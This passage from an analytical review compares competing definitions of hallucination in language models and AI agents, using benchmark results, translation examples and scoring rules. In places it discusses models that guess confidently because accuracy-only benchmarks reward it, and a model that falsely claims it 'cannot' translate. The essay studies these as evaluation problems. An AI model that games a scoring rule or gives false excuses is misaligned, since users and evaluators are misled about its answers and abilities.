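This table is in some tension with the formal definition, because the table is about a model's beliefs, while the definition is about claims that a user can observe, and a model's claims can differ from its beliefs. Liu and colleagues accept that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world may still hallucinate by claiming more than its partial information supports. Yet they also describe hallucinations as the errors that correspond to incorrect beliefs, and they put cases where a model is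 internally uncertain but has learned to sound sure into a separate class of incentive errors. Under the formal definition, a false claim counts as a hallucination whatever produced it. This definition is also much easier to apply, since a grader needs only the output and the reference world.

The line between planning errors and instruction-following failures is also blurred. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, classified 841 errors in 148 recorded agent runs. They list "Instruction Non-compliance" and "Goal Deviation" separately from hallucinations, much as Liu and colleagues would, but Gangal worked on both papers, so the agreement is not independent. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) objects that those two categories describe the same failure. In one TRAIL run, both labels are attached to a single act, in which the agent answered from memory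 instead of using the search tool it was supposed to use. This overlap is a problem for counting planning errors, but it matters little to the false-claim definition, which excludes the act from hallucination under either label if the answer was true.

### Four replies to a request for a translation

Liu and colleagues don't apply their definition to refusals or to translations into the wrong language, so the verdicts in this part are inferences from it.

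Suppose a user asks for a Japanese translation of "The shop closes at six." The reference world W has to include the source sentence and what its words mean, rather than the shop's real closing time. It is less obvious whether W should also include facts about the reply, such as its language, or about the model, such as what it can do. For now, let W include both.

The table lists the claims in each reply twice. The first list includes only the claims that the words express. The second adds the claim that the reply is what the user requested, wherever the model offers something as a translation.

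| Reply | Claims in the words | Verdict on those claims | Verdict if offering a reply also claims that it is what the user requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate Chinese translation | The shop closes at six: true to the source | No hallucination | Hallucination, since the sentence isn't Japanese |
| The English sentence, copied | The shop closes at six: true to the source | No hallucination | Hallucination, since the sentence isn't a translation |
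| "No." | None | No hallucination | No hallucination, since the model offers no translation |
| "I cannot translate this," from a model that can | The model is unable to translate the sentence: false | Hallucination | Hallucination |

On the narrower reading, the first three replies are only instruction-following failures. The bare refusal is the clearest case, because the definition requires at least one false claim and the refusal makes no claims. A model that never answers would therefore get a perfect score under this definition.

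The last reply in the table is harder to classify than it looks. If W covers only the source sentence, it doesn't include the model's abilities, so the claim is unknown and the reply isn't a hallucination. "Cannot" may also mean "am not allowed to", which could be true. A grader would also have to establish that the model can do the translation, presumably by asking again, and decide what to conclude if it succeeds on three attempts out of ten. Still, it seems right for the definition to treat the false excuse more severely than the blunt "No." Both leave the user without a translation, but the excuse could also persuade the user that the model can't do it.

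### Whether a reply claims to be what the user requested

Someone who wants to count wrong-language output as a hallucination and keep the false-claim definition could draw on the right-hand column of the table to argue that the model has implicitly made a false claim. People who ask for a sentence in Japanese and get a sentence back will normally take it to be Japanese, and a person who knowingly gave them Chinese without comment would have misled them.

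Liu and colleagues give this argument some support. Their formal definition refers to claims that an output expresses, but elsewhere they write that an output hallucinates if it "implies at least one observable claim" that is false. The Submit button case relies on an implied claim, since a click is not a statement. The argument is also compatible with their notation. Their truth function takes the user's input x as well as the claim, so it could check the claim "this is what you asked for" against the request.

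But the argument applies to nearly every failure. A poem with nine words in a line that should have eight would contain an implicit claim that it meets the user's conditions, and so would a list of two explorers when the user asked for three. If every attempt contains such a claim, every failed attempt contains a false one, and the false-claim definition covers the same failures as the broad definition, except refusals and silence.

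A designer could limit an output's implied claims to what must be true for the output to make sense. Under this rule, clicking a nonexistent Submit button counts as a hallucination because the click presupposes that the button exists. A reply in the wrong language doesn't count, since a Chinese sentence makes sense whatever language the user wanted. This rule seems closest to what Liu and colleagues intend, though they don't state it. They acknowledge that extracting claims "remains a benchmark-design choice", and that hedged or probabilistic claims may need their own rules.

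Even with that rule, small differences in wording can change whether a reply counts as a hallucination. If the model writes "Here is the Japanese translation:" above the Chinese sentence, it makes an explicit false claim, so the reply is a hallucination on any reading. Without the preface, the same reply doesn't count as one. Two models could therefore make the same mistake equally often and get very different hallucination rates because one introduces its answers more often.

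Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, avoid the problem by restricting the form of answers. They give models information about worlds that a computer program can check completely, including rooms laid out on a grid, chess positions and records of work at a Linux command line. The models answer narrow questions with responses such as yes or no, a number, a location or "can't determine". Each answer amounts to one claim, so no grader has to decide what a paragraph implies. The researchers can also explicitly vary the conflict policy. In some of the grid rooms, a signpost contradicts what the model has observed, and the policy is to trust the observation.

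Of the models Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning had the lowest overall hallucination rates: 5.0 percent in the grid rooms, 0.3 percent in chess under standard conditions, and 5.9 percent on the command-line tasks. It still answered wrongly 23.1 percent of the time on command-line questions where the correct answer was that the evidence didn't settle the matter. These rates are precise because the setting is so restricted, but they are also just error rates. Liu and colleagues report the same command-line result as 94.1 percent accuracy. Treating errors as hallucinations is mostly harmless when every answer is a claim. However, a true answer in a format the scoring program couldn't read would presumably count as a hallucination, even though the model's only mistake would be not following the format instructions.

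### Benchmarks that count ignored instructions

Other researchers who study agents do count departures from the instructions as hallucinations. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025, a different team from that of *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*) calls an agent's action a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the agent's own history, or what the agent can observe. The instruction category covers actions that violate the user's objective, overstep a constraint or pursue an irrelevant goal.

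They don't count every mistake as a hallucination. They write that a hallucinated action results from fabricated or misperceived information, whereas an agent may go to the wrong page because it doesn't know the software. Their examples of unfaithfulness to instructions are using an invented set of commands and acting on intentions that the user never expressed. Both involve something made up, so Liu and colleagues could easily accept them. The category is wider than these examples, though, because an agent can overstep a constraint without misperceiving anything.

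To measure hallucination, Zhang and colleagues paused agents at points where earlier agents had tended to go wrong, asked each model for its next action, and had an LLM judge score it. The hallucination rate is the share of actions that received the lowest score. Among the models they could test in full, the rate ranged from 29 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. The models are old, the situations were chosen for their difficulty, and the judge agreed with human labels only about 76 percent of the time, so the individual cases are more informative than the rates.

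In one case, the agent has to send a presentation to a colleague over a chat system but can't get the interface to work. It reports that it has tried several times, gives the file's location, asks the user to send it by hand, and marks the task as not completed. Zhang and colleagues list this premature abandonment among the hallucinated behaviors, though they note that such agents "do not hallucinate success". If the agent's report is accurate, it contains no false claim, so by Liu and colleagues' definition the agent gave up too early but didn't hallucinate. The scoring instructions for this situation seem consistent with this definition, since they give the lowest score only to agents that carry on as if the failed step had worked. A judge that followed them closely need not have counted this case as a hallucination.

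The two definitions also disagree in the opposite direction. Another agent has to ask a company's chief technology officer to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. The officer asks how long the inspection will last, and the agent, which has no information about this, replies that it should take one to two weeks. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a central example of hallucination. On Liu and colleagues' definition, the estimate's status is unknown, like that of the population of Freedonia, because nothing in the agent's world makes it false. It therefore doesn't count as a hallucination unless the designer treats unsupported claims as false. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, has a rule that handles both cases better. It counts invented information as a hallucination when the agent asserts it as truth, which would include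 the estimate but not the response of the agent that honestly gave up.

*HalluClear*, which studies agents that operate phone and computer screens, dispenses with claims altogether. Let s be the information available to the agent, a the action it takes and a* the best action open to it. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent assigns to an action, and Q(s, a) for the result to expect from taking that action and then continuing as well as possible. The action is a hallucination if

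π(a | s) > π(a* | s) and Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. In words, the agent prefers an action that is clearly worse than the best one available. Nobody can compute Q exactly, so human experts who see only what the agent sees stand in for the ideal. Truth plays no part in the formula, and a planning error in Liu and colleagues' sense could easily satisfy it.

*HalluClear* strictly defines instruction hallucination, its subtype for ignored instructions. If the instruction is "Go back to the previous screen", the agent may tap an arrow on the screen or use the phone's own back command. If it is "Click on the back button on the screen", the agent must tap the arrow, and using the back command counts as a hallucination even if it leads to the same place.

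The researchers argue that this isn't pedantic, because the agent has access to only part of the system and can't verify that the two actions have the same effect. An agent that treats an instruction as redundant should at least state this in its reasoning, but agents specialized for operating screens often proceed as if the instruction weren't there. UI-TARS-1.5, one such agent, was told to click on the first slide of a presentation and tried to open the settings panel instead. It made fewer perception errors than a general-purpose model but more errors of this kind, and the researchers suggest that specialized training may have made it overconfident.

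That is a good reason to want agents to obey step-by-step instructions, but a weaker reason to call disobedience a hallucination. The agent's supposed fault is assuming without justification that two actions are equivalent, and that assumption may be true. If it is, the back command leads to the same screen as the button, so the difference in Q should be about zero. The action then doesn't satisfy *HalluClear*'s formula unless obedience has value in itself.

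### Misread requests and unmet requests

The two sides are closer than their definitions suggest when a model misunderstands what the user wants. Liu and colleagues include instructions in H, the history that forms part of the reference world. If the user asked for Japanese and the model writes "You asked for Chinese, so here it is", it has therefore made a false claim about that world. This is very nearly what Hao and colleagues mean by intent hallucination, where a model responds to a set of constraints that the user never gave.

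The two sides disagree about cases where a model understands the request and says nothing false but still doesn't do what the user asked. Liu and colleagues treat the request as something the model can be right or wrong about. Supporters of the broad definition accept this but also treat the request as a standard the output has to meet, so they count failing to meet it as a kind of unfaithfulness even when the model gets every fact right. More accurate labeling wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides can agree on everything the model did and believed.

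The output alone often doesn't show whether the model misread the request or ignored it. If a model wrongly replies in Chinese, a researcher could ask it which language the user wanted. But a correct answer would show only that the model can read the request when asked about it, and the model might still have misread it the first time. Liu and colleagues' formula can still classify the output, because it uses only the claims the output contains. The drawback is that it puts misread and ignored requests in the same class whenever the model doesn't mention what it thought the user wanted.

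## The view that a hallucination must be a confident error

Kim and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that show no doubt, because a false claim does less harm when it is expressed with doubt. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but it may have been 2019" has more reason to look the date up than someone who reads "It was 2019." Many older definitions instead required a hallucination to be plausible, but that requirement excludes very little now that models write fluently about nearly everything.

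On this view, a response is confident as long as it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. A model that states a date without hedging has given a confident answer, even if it would give a different date each time someone asked. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) defend much the same definition in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They describe an error with a suitable hedge as "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

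### Labeling a question step by step

Kim and colleagues also want to know whether a model that answers wrongly could have answered correctly. They test this by asking the same question again in other ways, without adding hints, which they call re-elicitation. A question that the model first gets wrong receives one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion: at least one of the other attempts is correct. The name comes from a trick question in psychology, about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's.
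- Expressed uncertainty: no attempt is correct, and at least one admits doubt.
- Confabulation: every attempt is wrong and none admits doubt.

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, and expressed uncertainty doesn't.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, supply a question that shows how this works. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". GPT-4o replied that it was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". Kim and colleagues would label the question as follows:

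1. Compare the reply with the correct title. It is wrong, so the question needs a label.
2. Write 30 paraphrases, such as "What is Adam Kalai's doctoral thesis called?" Combine each with three instructions that ask for a bare answer and with five settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. This gives 450 further attempts.
3. Look for the correct title. If it turns up even once, the question is a semantic illusion.
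4. If it never turns up, look for an admission of doubt. A single "I don't know" makes the label expressed uncertainty.
5. If there is no admission of doubt either, the question is a confabulation.

A second version of the test adds a fourth instruction, which tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases give nearly the same labels as 30, so other researchers could use the method with fairly little compute.

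The labels don't quite match the definition, because they are assigned to questions, while the definition is about replies. Suppose GPT-4o gives a user the wrong title without hedging, then answers "I don't know" in one of the 450 later attempts. The question is labelled expressed uncertainty, which doesn't count as hallucination, although the user received a confident falsehood. Or suppose the model first answers "I don't know" and a paraphrase later brings out the right title. The question is then labelled a semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination, although the user was never told anything false. Checking the original reply for doubt first, and using re-elicitation only to classify confident errors, would fix both cases.

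Lucky guesses are another difficulty, because a model that has no idea which US state a person was born in will probably name the right one at least once in 450 attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't give the answers away, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses. Still, a single lucky guess doesn't explain the typical semantic illusion. At the median, Gemma 3 12B answered 17 percent of the variants correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 13 percent.

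The word "confabulation" also has conflicting uses, even in two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call that a semantic illusion, since the right answer does come up, and they keep "confabulation" for errors that no rewording corrects.

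### What researchers mean by the word

To find out how common their definition is, Kim and colleagues sorted the 91 conference papers in their review by what each one counts as a hallucination:

| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a supplied text | 19 | 21% |
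| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Defining hallucination as confident error is a minority position, though not a rare one. The audit has no category for definitions based on following instructions, so it can't show how many researchers hold the broad view.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the new labels. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. This is good evidence of a gap between what researchers believe and what they measure, at least among those who replied. It is weaker evidence for the confident-error definition, because a researcher who counts any false claim as a hallucination could also want to count "I don't know" answers separately, and would have agreed.

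### What hallucination detectors pick up

If researchers don't separate confident errors from admissions of doubt, their tools may be good at finding the wrong one. Kim and colleagues tested this by rerunning 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and short factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. They gave the methods only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels.

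The first figure in each cell of the table is from the test without the invitation to say "I don't know", and the second is from the test with it. The last three rows are averages for methods that rely on signs of uncertainty.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the questions that the models got wrong | 36% / 4% | 62% / 64% | 2% / 32% |
| Average hallucination score, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
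| Share that the detectors missed | 34% / 50% | 36% / 36% | 23% / 31% |
| Share of detected errors that the methods corrected | 4% / 2% | 30% / 30% | 0% / 0.4% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty and missed it least often, although it isn't hallucination on this definition. Kim and colleagues conclude that a detector can appear to work well just by flagging expressions of doubt.

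The evidence doesn't quite establish that. With the invitation added, confabulations fell from 36 percent of the wrong answers to 4 percent, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 percent to 32. Most of the questions that drew expressed uncertainty in the second version must therefore have drawn confabulations in the first. The detectors were judging the model on the original question, and if it gave a flat wrong answer there, as it may well have, they were right to flag it. They may also be usefully detecting that the model would admit ignorance if invited to. The methods also differed greatly, with standard deviations in miss rates of 21 to 34 percentage points, larger than most of the gaps between labels.

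The same change shows how sensitive the hallucination rate is to how answers are labeled. Confabulations and semantic illusions together make up 98 percent of the wrong answers in the first version and 68 percent in the second. This drop came from adding one instruction to the labeling procedure, with no change to the models.

The results on correction are more convincing. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they detected and almost none of the confabulations. The label seems to predict which errors are easy to fix, because the gap also appeared for methods that don't reword anything. Without that result, the gap might be explained by the definition of a semantic illusion, which is a question that the model can sometimes get right. Only methods that Kim and colleagues class as using external knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations,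 about 20 percent. That class has only three methods, and one of them, Hao and colleagues' Constraint Score, doesn't look facts up.

Detectors that read the model's internal states did best on confabulations, and those that relied on the model's own words did worst. That makes sense, because a confabulation contains no words of doubt.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why models so often answer when they should admit ignorance. Part of it concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This holds even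 if the training data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that answer. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, then

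- guessing earns p points on average, and
- "I don't know" earns 0.

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of a random guess at a birthday.

The remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty of L points, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, and a penalty of 3 points makes it worthwhile above 75 percent. (The 2025 paper gives the second penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

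OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, has figures that show how much this matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined the other 52 percent. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. Per 100 questions, their scores would be:

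| Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 24 |
| 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| 3 points | −56 | −201 |

Without a penalty for errors, o4-mini scores slightly higher despite making almost three times as many of them. A penalty of only about 0.04 points per error would make the two scores equal. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

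Faulting models for guessing isn't entirely fair if nobody told them that errors would be penalized. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose that benchmarks state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when they do. They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and gave no answer if it judged its two responses inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors for every model, but it also reduced correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

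The scoring argument is a strong reason to count admissions of doubt separately from wrong answers, but it doesn't show that "hallucination" must mean a confident error. Kalai and colleagues themselves define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and a penalty for false answers works the same way whatever they are called. Liu and colleagues' definition would also exclude a plain "I don't know".

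### When doubt is useful

If expressing doubt is enough to keep an error from counting as a hallucination, a model could reach a hallucination rate of zero by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer. Kim and colleagues' rule allows this because it depends only on whether the response contains signs of doubt. Yona and colleagues instead require the wording to reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Under that standard, hedging every answer is a fault, because readers can't use the hedges to decide which answers to check.

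They prefer hedging to declining to answer because a model's confidence is a fairly poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. In their simulation, the model starts with an error rate of 25 percent, and a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one 71 percent of the time, which is typical of published results. To bring errors down to 5 percent by declining the doubtful questions, the model has to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. If it answers those questions with an honest hedge instead, the user keeps the correct answers and has some warning about the wrong ones.

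The confident-error view and the false-claim view differ only slightly on hedged answers. Liu and colleagues hold that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. They would exclude the hedged claim from their definition unless it were precise enough to test, such as "X is 70% likely to be true".

### Confident failures to follow an instruction

A model that says it isn't sure how to translate a sentence, and doesn't translate it, has failed to follow the user's instruction. On the confident-error view, this failure is not a hallucination.

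This view is much less clear about a fluent reply in the wrong language. Kim and colleagues label replies by comparing them with a correct answer, and they tested only factual questions that have one. Suppose again that a user wants a sentence in Japanese and the model translates it accurately into Chinese. If the correct answer is a Japanese sentence, the reply is wrong and shows no doubt, so it counts as a hallucination. If the reply only has to preserve the meaning of the source, it is correct and doesn't count as one. Kim and colleagues note that researchers measure incorrectness against a source, the facts or an instruction, but their definition doesn't specify which standard to use. Supporters of the broad definition and supporters of the false-claim definition could therefore both require confidence and still disagree about the Chinese sentence.

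Requiring confidence wouldn't narrow the broad definition much. Models rarely express doubt about which language they are writing in or how many words are in a line of verse, so nearly all such failures would count as confident. Even when a model does express doubt, it can be about the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks for a Spanish version of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies, "I think it's Paris, but you may want to check." The model hedges about a fact it got right and gives no sign that it misunderstood the task, yet a grader who looks only for words of doubt would excuse the error.

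Kalai and colleagues face a similar problem when a model answers a different question from the one the user meant. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about cellphones. They say such cases fall outside their definition of error because neither the prompt nor the response shows what the user had in mind. A request for a translation is an easier case because the prompt shows what the user wanted, but a grader still has to decide whether failing to provide it is the relevant kind of error.

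Sometimes the two kinds of failure coincide. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each reply was a confident error and also broke the instruction. All three definitions count these replies as hallucinations.

### An agent that knows it is unsure

Liu and colleagues object to treating hallucination as mainly a problem of confidence, because admitting doubt doesn't correct a wrong picture of the world. They describe an agent whose internal picture of a web page is missing the page's Submit button. If the agent's confidence matches its knowledge, it may say that it isn't sure how to complete the task, which avoids a false claim but leaves the form unsubmitted.

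A defender of the confident-error view can accept all of this. The definition is meant to pick out errors that mislead people, and an agent that fails but reports its uncertainty hasn't misled anyone. Liu and colleagues agree that such an agent hasn't hallucinated, since they accept that a model with a poor picture of the world can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Their objection therefore counts against relying on abstention as a cure, but not against the definition.

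Yona and colleagues' work suggests a further reply, which is that uncertainty can help an agent correct its understanding. An agent that registers its doubt can reread the page or search for the missing control before it gives up, while a confident agent has no reason to do either. Yona and colleagues argue that access to tools makes awareness of uncertainty more important, because the agent has to decide when to look something up and whether to trust what it finds.

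This reply works only if the agent is unsure. If it is convinced that the page has no Submit button, it will report that and stop, because it has no doubt that would make it check again. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and concede that only better knowledge can reduce them.

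## Wrong-language, untranslated and off-topic output

The three definitions agree most closely on translations that are unrelated to their source. Ji and colleagues reproduce an example in which a system translates a German sentence about the need for more rigorous checks into English that begins "Blood alone moves the wheel of history". This output departs from the instruction, misrepresents the source and contains no sign of uncertainty. Researchers were calling such output hallucination years before there were chatbots that could take instructions.

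### Translations about something else

Detached translations are rare in most languages, so researchers have to search for them. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used a collection of translations that Nuno Guerreiro and colleagues had built. Guerreiro's team ran a German-English translation system on 1.8 million sentences held back from its training, and used ten automatic methods to find suspicious translations. Professional annotators labeled 3,415 of these, judging 323 to be hallucinations, 1,044 to be less severe errors and 2,048 to be correct. The hallucinations are about 1 in 5,600 of all the translations, but the true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the translations that the automatic methods didn't flag.

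The annotators used the word "hallucination" only for severe errors that were detached from the source. The source supports none of the content in a fully detached translation and fails to support a large part of a strongly detached one. The annotators also counted output that repeats words or phrases by mistake. Under the broad definition, the 1,044 lesser errors would also count, raising the total from 323 to 1,367.

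Some evidence suggests that detached translations are a separate kind of failure, not just very bad translations. Dale and colleagues measured how much the source sentence contributed to each word of the output, relative to the words the system had already written. The contribution was unusually low for fully detached translations, but similar for lesser errors and correct translations. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of the fully detached translations, 67 percent of the flagged output was fully detached. The figure was 31 percent for the best earlier method, which used the probability that the system gave to its own output. The boundary is less clear for strongly detached translations, since some resembled the fully detached ones on this measure and others resembled ordinary errors.

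The false-claim definition counts even these cases only if we assume that a translation makes a claim about what somebody else wrote. Dale and colleagues imagine a system that receives a sentence about a marvelous view from a window and produces "The staff were very friendly and helpful". The source doesn't show whether the staff were friendly, so the sentence could be merely unknown, and Liu and colleagues don't count unknown claims as hallucinations. But readers will take it to mean that the guest praised the staff, which is false.

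Presenting a text as a translation implies that the author of the source wrote what it says. This is a narrower claim than that the output is what the user requested. By this narrower standard, a translation detached from its source is a hallucination, but not every failed request is. For example, an accurate translation into the wrong language still correctly reports what the author wrote.

For major languages, detached translations have nearly disappeared. Wu and colleagues found that leading language models had hallucination rates near zero on older translation benchmarks. The problem persists in languages for which developers have little training text. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google's and Microsoft's translation services and five language models on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. They ran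 the tests in May and June 2026. Their examples include translations into English from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, from Kanuri, which people speak around Lake Chad, and from Nigerian Fulfulde:

| Source language | Model | What the original was about | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanuri | GPT-5.4 | Surveillance measures that would have to expire | A remark that people have ten fingers and ten toes |
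| Nigerian Fulfulde | GPT-4o | A patient's fever | An instruction to prepare a mat for prayer |
| Kanuri | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Face masks in Panama | An account of how the Panama Papers exposed hidden wealth |
| Dinka | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Drive-in tests in large cities on 19 March | A report that many people took a test and that others remembered them in prayer |

The first two translations are fully detached from the source. In the third, the model seems to have recognized the word "Panama" and built an unrelated sentence around it. The fourth keeps the date and the testing but adds the prayers, so it is closer to the unsupported additions researchers find in summaries. All four contain no sign of doubt and would count as hallucinations on the broad definition. They would also count on the false-claim definition if a translation implies that the author wrote what it contains.

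Such output can do harm. Gemini translated another Dinka text, which was about coveralls, as a statement that the World Health Organization had not yet approved masks to prevent the spread of COVID-19. An English-speaking aid worker could not tell from the translation that it was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues describe this error analysis as preliminary and don't give a rate for detached translations. They had four people rate 42 of Gemini's translations from Dinka against the English originals, and each rater put between 38 and 60 percent in the lowest category. That category includes output in the wrong language and misleading mistranslations as well as invented content, so these percentages aren't hallucination rates. The raters also didn't see the Dinka text, so they couldn't have noticed if an error came from it.

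### Text left in the source language

Untranslated output is harder to classify. Ji and colleagues list output left mostly in the source language as an example of hallucinatory content, citing the 2018 study *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. Supporters of the broad definition can therefore point out that this use of the word is older than ChatGPT.

But according to the same part of the survey, most researchers count a translation as a hallucination when it is completely disconnected from the source. A copy of the source is as connected to it as a text can be, and neither loses nor invents information.

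The tools that find detached translations would probably miss this failure. LaBSE, one of the best detectors Dale and colleagues tested, represents the meanings of the source and the translation as lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. An exact copy of the source would get a perfect score. Dale and colleagues also gave their annotators a separate label, "undertranslation", for output that contains no hallucination but leaves a significant part of the source untranslated. This conflicts with Ji and colleagues' list, although both groups use the idea of detachment from the source.

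Untranslated text is also less likely to mislead than a detached translation. Ji and colleagues warn that people who aren't fluent in the target language have trouble spotting hallucinated translations, and a detached translation looks to them like any other text in a language they can't read. But someone who writes in English, requests Korean and gets English back can see the problem at once. Untranslated text is riskier when software passes it on to other people without anyone reading it first.

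Leaving text untranslated can be correct, for example when the source is only a brand name such as "Sky Q Mini Box". A program that flagged every identical output would therefore count some good translations as hallucinations. Wu and colleagues allow for such cases by asking their LLM judges whether leaving the text unchanged was appropriate.

### What HalloMTBench found

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, HalloMTBench, around their argument that translation hallucination should include departures from the instruction. They created it in four steps:

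1. They drew 370,000 sentence pairs for each of 11 target languages, or about 4.07 million in all. English was always the source.
2. Four models translated every English sentence: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max. This gave about 16 million translations.
3. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) examined each translation. If at least two flagged it, it went to human experts.
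4. Five professional linguists checked the flagged translations and sorted them into four categories: untranslated content, incorrect target language, extraneous addition and repetition.

The result was 5,435 confirmed cases. Wu and colleagues then gave the English sentences from these cases to 17 models, including the original four, and had the same three judges score the new translations. The hallucination rate is the share of translations that fell into any of the four categories.

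| Model | Hallucination rate on HalloMTBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.53% |
| GPT-4o | 33.61% |
| Most of the other models | Up to nearly 58% |
| Seed-X-PPO-7B | 83.99% |

Wu and colleagues selected only sentences that had already caused at least one model to fail, so GPT-4o-mini's failure rate of about a third on the benchmark doesn't apply to its translations in general. The 5,435 confirmed cases amount to about 1 in 3,000 of the original translations. In the unselected data, the rate was highest for texts of fewer than 50 characters, at about 0.24 percent, or roughly 1 in 400. GPT-4o-mini's rate on the benchmark is more than 130 times that. The rate in the unselected data was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

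The selection also makes it harder to compare models. The failures came from four of the 17 models, so those four were tested partly on their own past mistakes, while the other 13 were tested only on mistakes made by other models. Two of the three models with the lowest rates were also judges, and a model may be less likely to flag its own additions. All 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model now.

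Wu and colleagues report that their judges agreed with the human experts on 93.68 percent of the extraneous additions and on 99.86 to 100 percent of the other cases. But the researchers measured agreement on the 5,435 confirmed cases, which were in the benchmark only because the same judges had flagged them earlier. The test therefore couldn't reveal failures the judges had missed, and it included no good translations that they might have flagged by mistake.

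The kinds of error are more informative than the overall rates. Among the confirmed cases, 69.2 percent of GPT-4o-mini's and 66.8 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were in the wrong language. For Qwen3-Max, 68.8 percent were additions, such as the television box that the speaker supposedly bought on Tmall. If two models with the same error profiles as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max each had 1,000 failures, both would have 1,000 hallucinations under the broad definition. If only additions counted, the first would have at most 308 and the second would have 688.

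Failures were also unevenly spread across languages. The benchmark has 1,025 cases for Portuguese, 784 for Japanese and 698 for Vietnamese, but only 51 for Chinese. When models used the wrong language, it tended to resemble the right one, such as Spanish for Portuguese or Chinese for Japanese. They confused Korean with Chinese much less often, which Wu and colleagues attribute to Korean's distinct script.

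Wu and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, makes wrong-language output worse. They mainly compare DeepSeek-V3, which had trouble with Arabic, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for which they report a wrong-language failure figure of 87.9 percent in Vietnamese. This comparison is weak evidence for a general effect because it covers only one pair of models, and the two had trouble in different languages.

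### A wrong-language example that may be correct

Labeling the language of an output is harder than it seems. Wu and colleagues illustrate the wrong-language category with the English heading "Small arms (24 September 1999; 26 September 2013)". They wanted Japanese, and the model returned:

小型武器(1999年9月24日;2013年9月26日)

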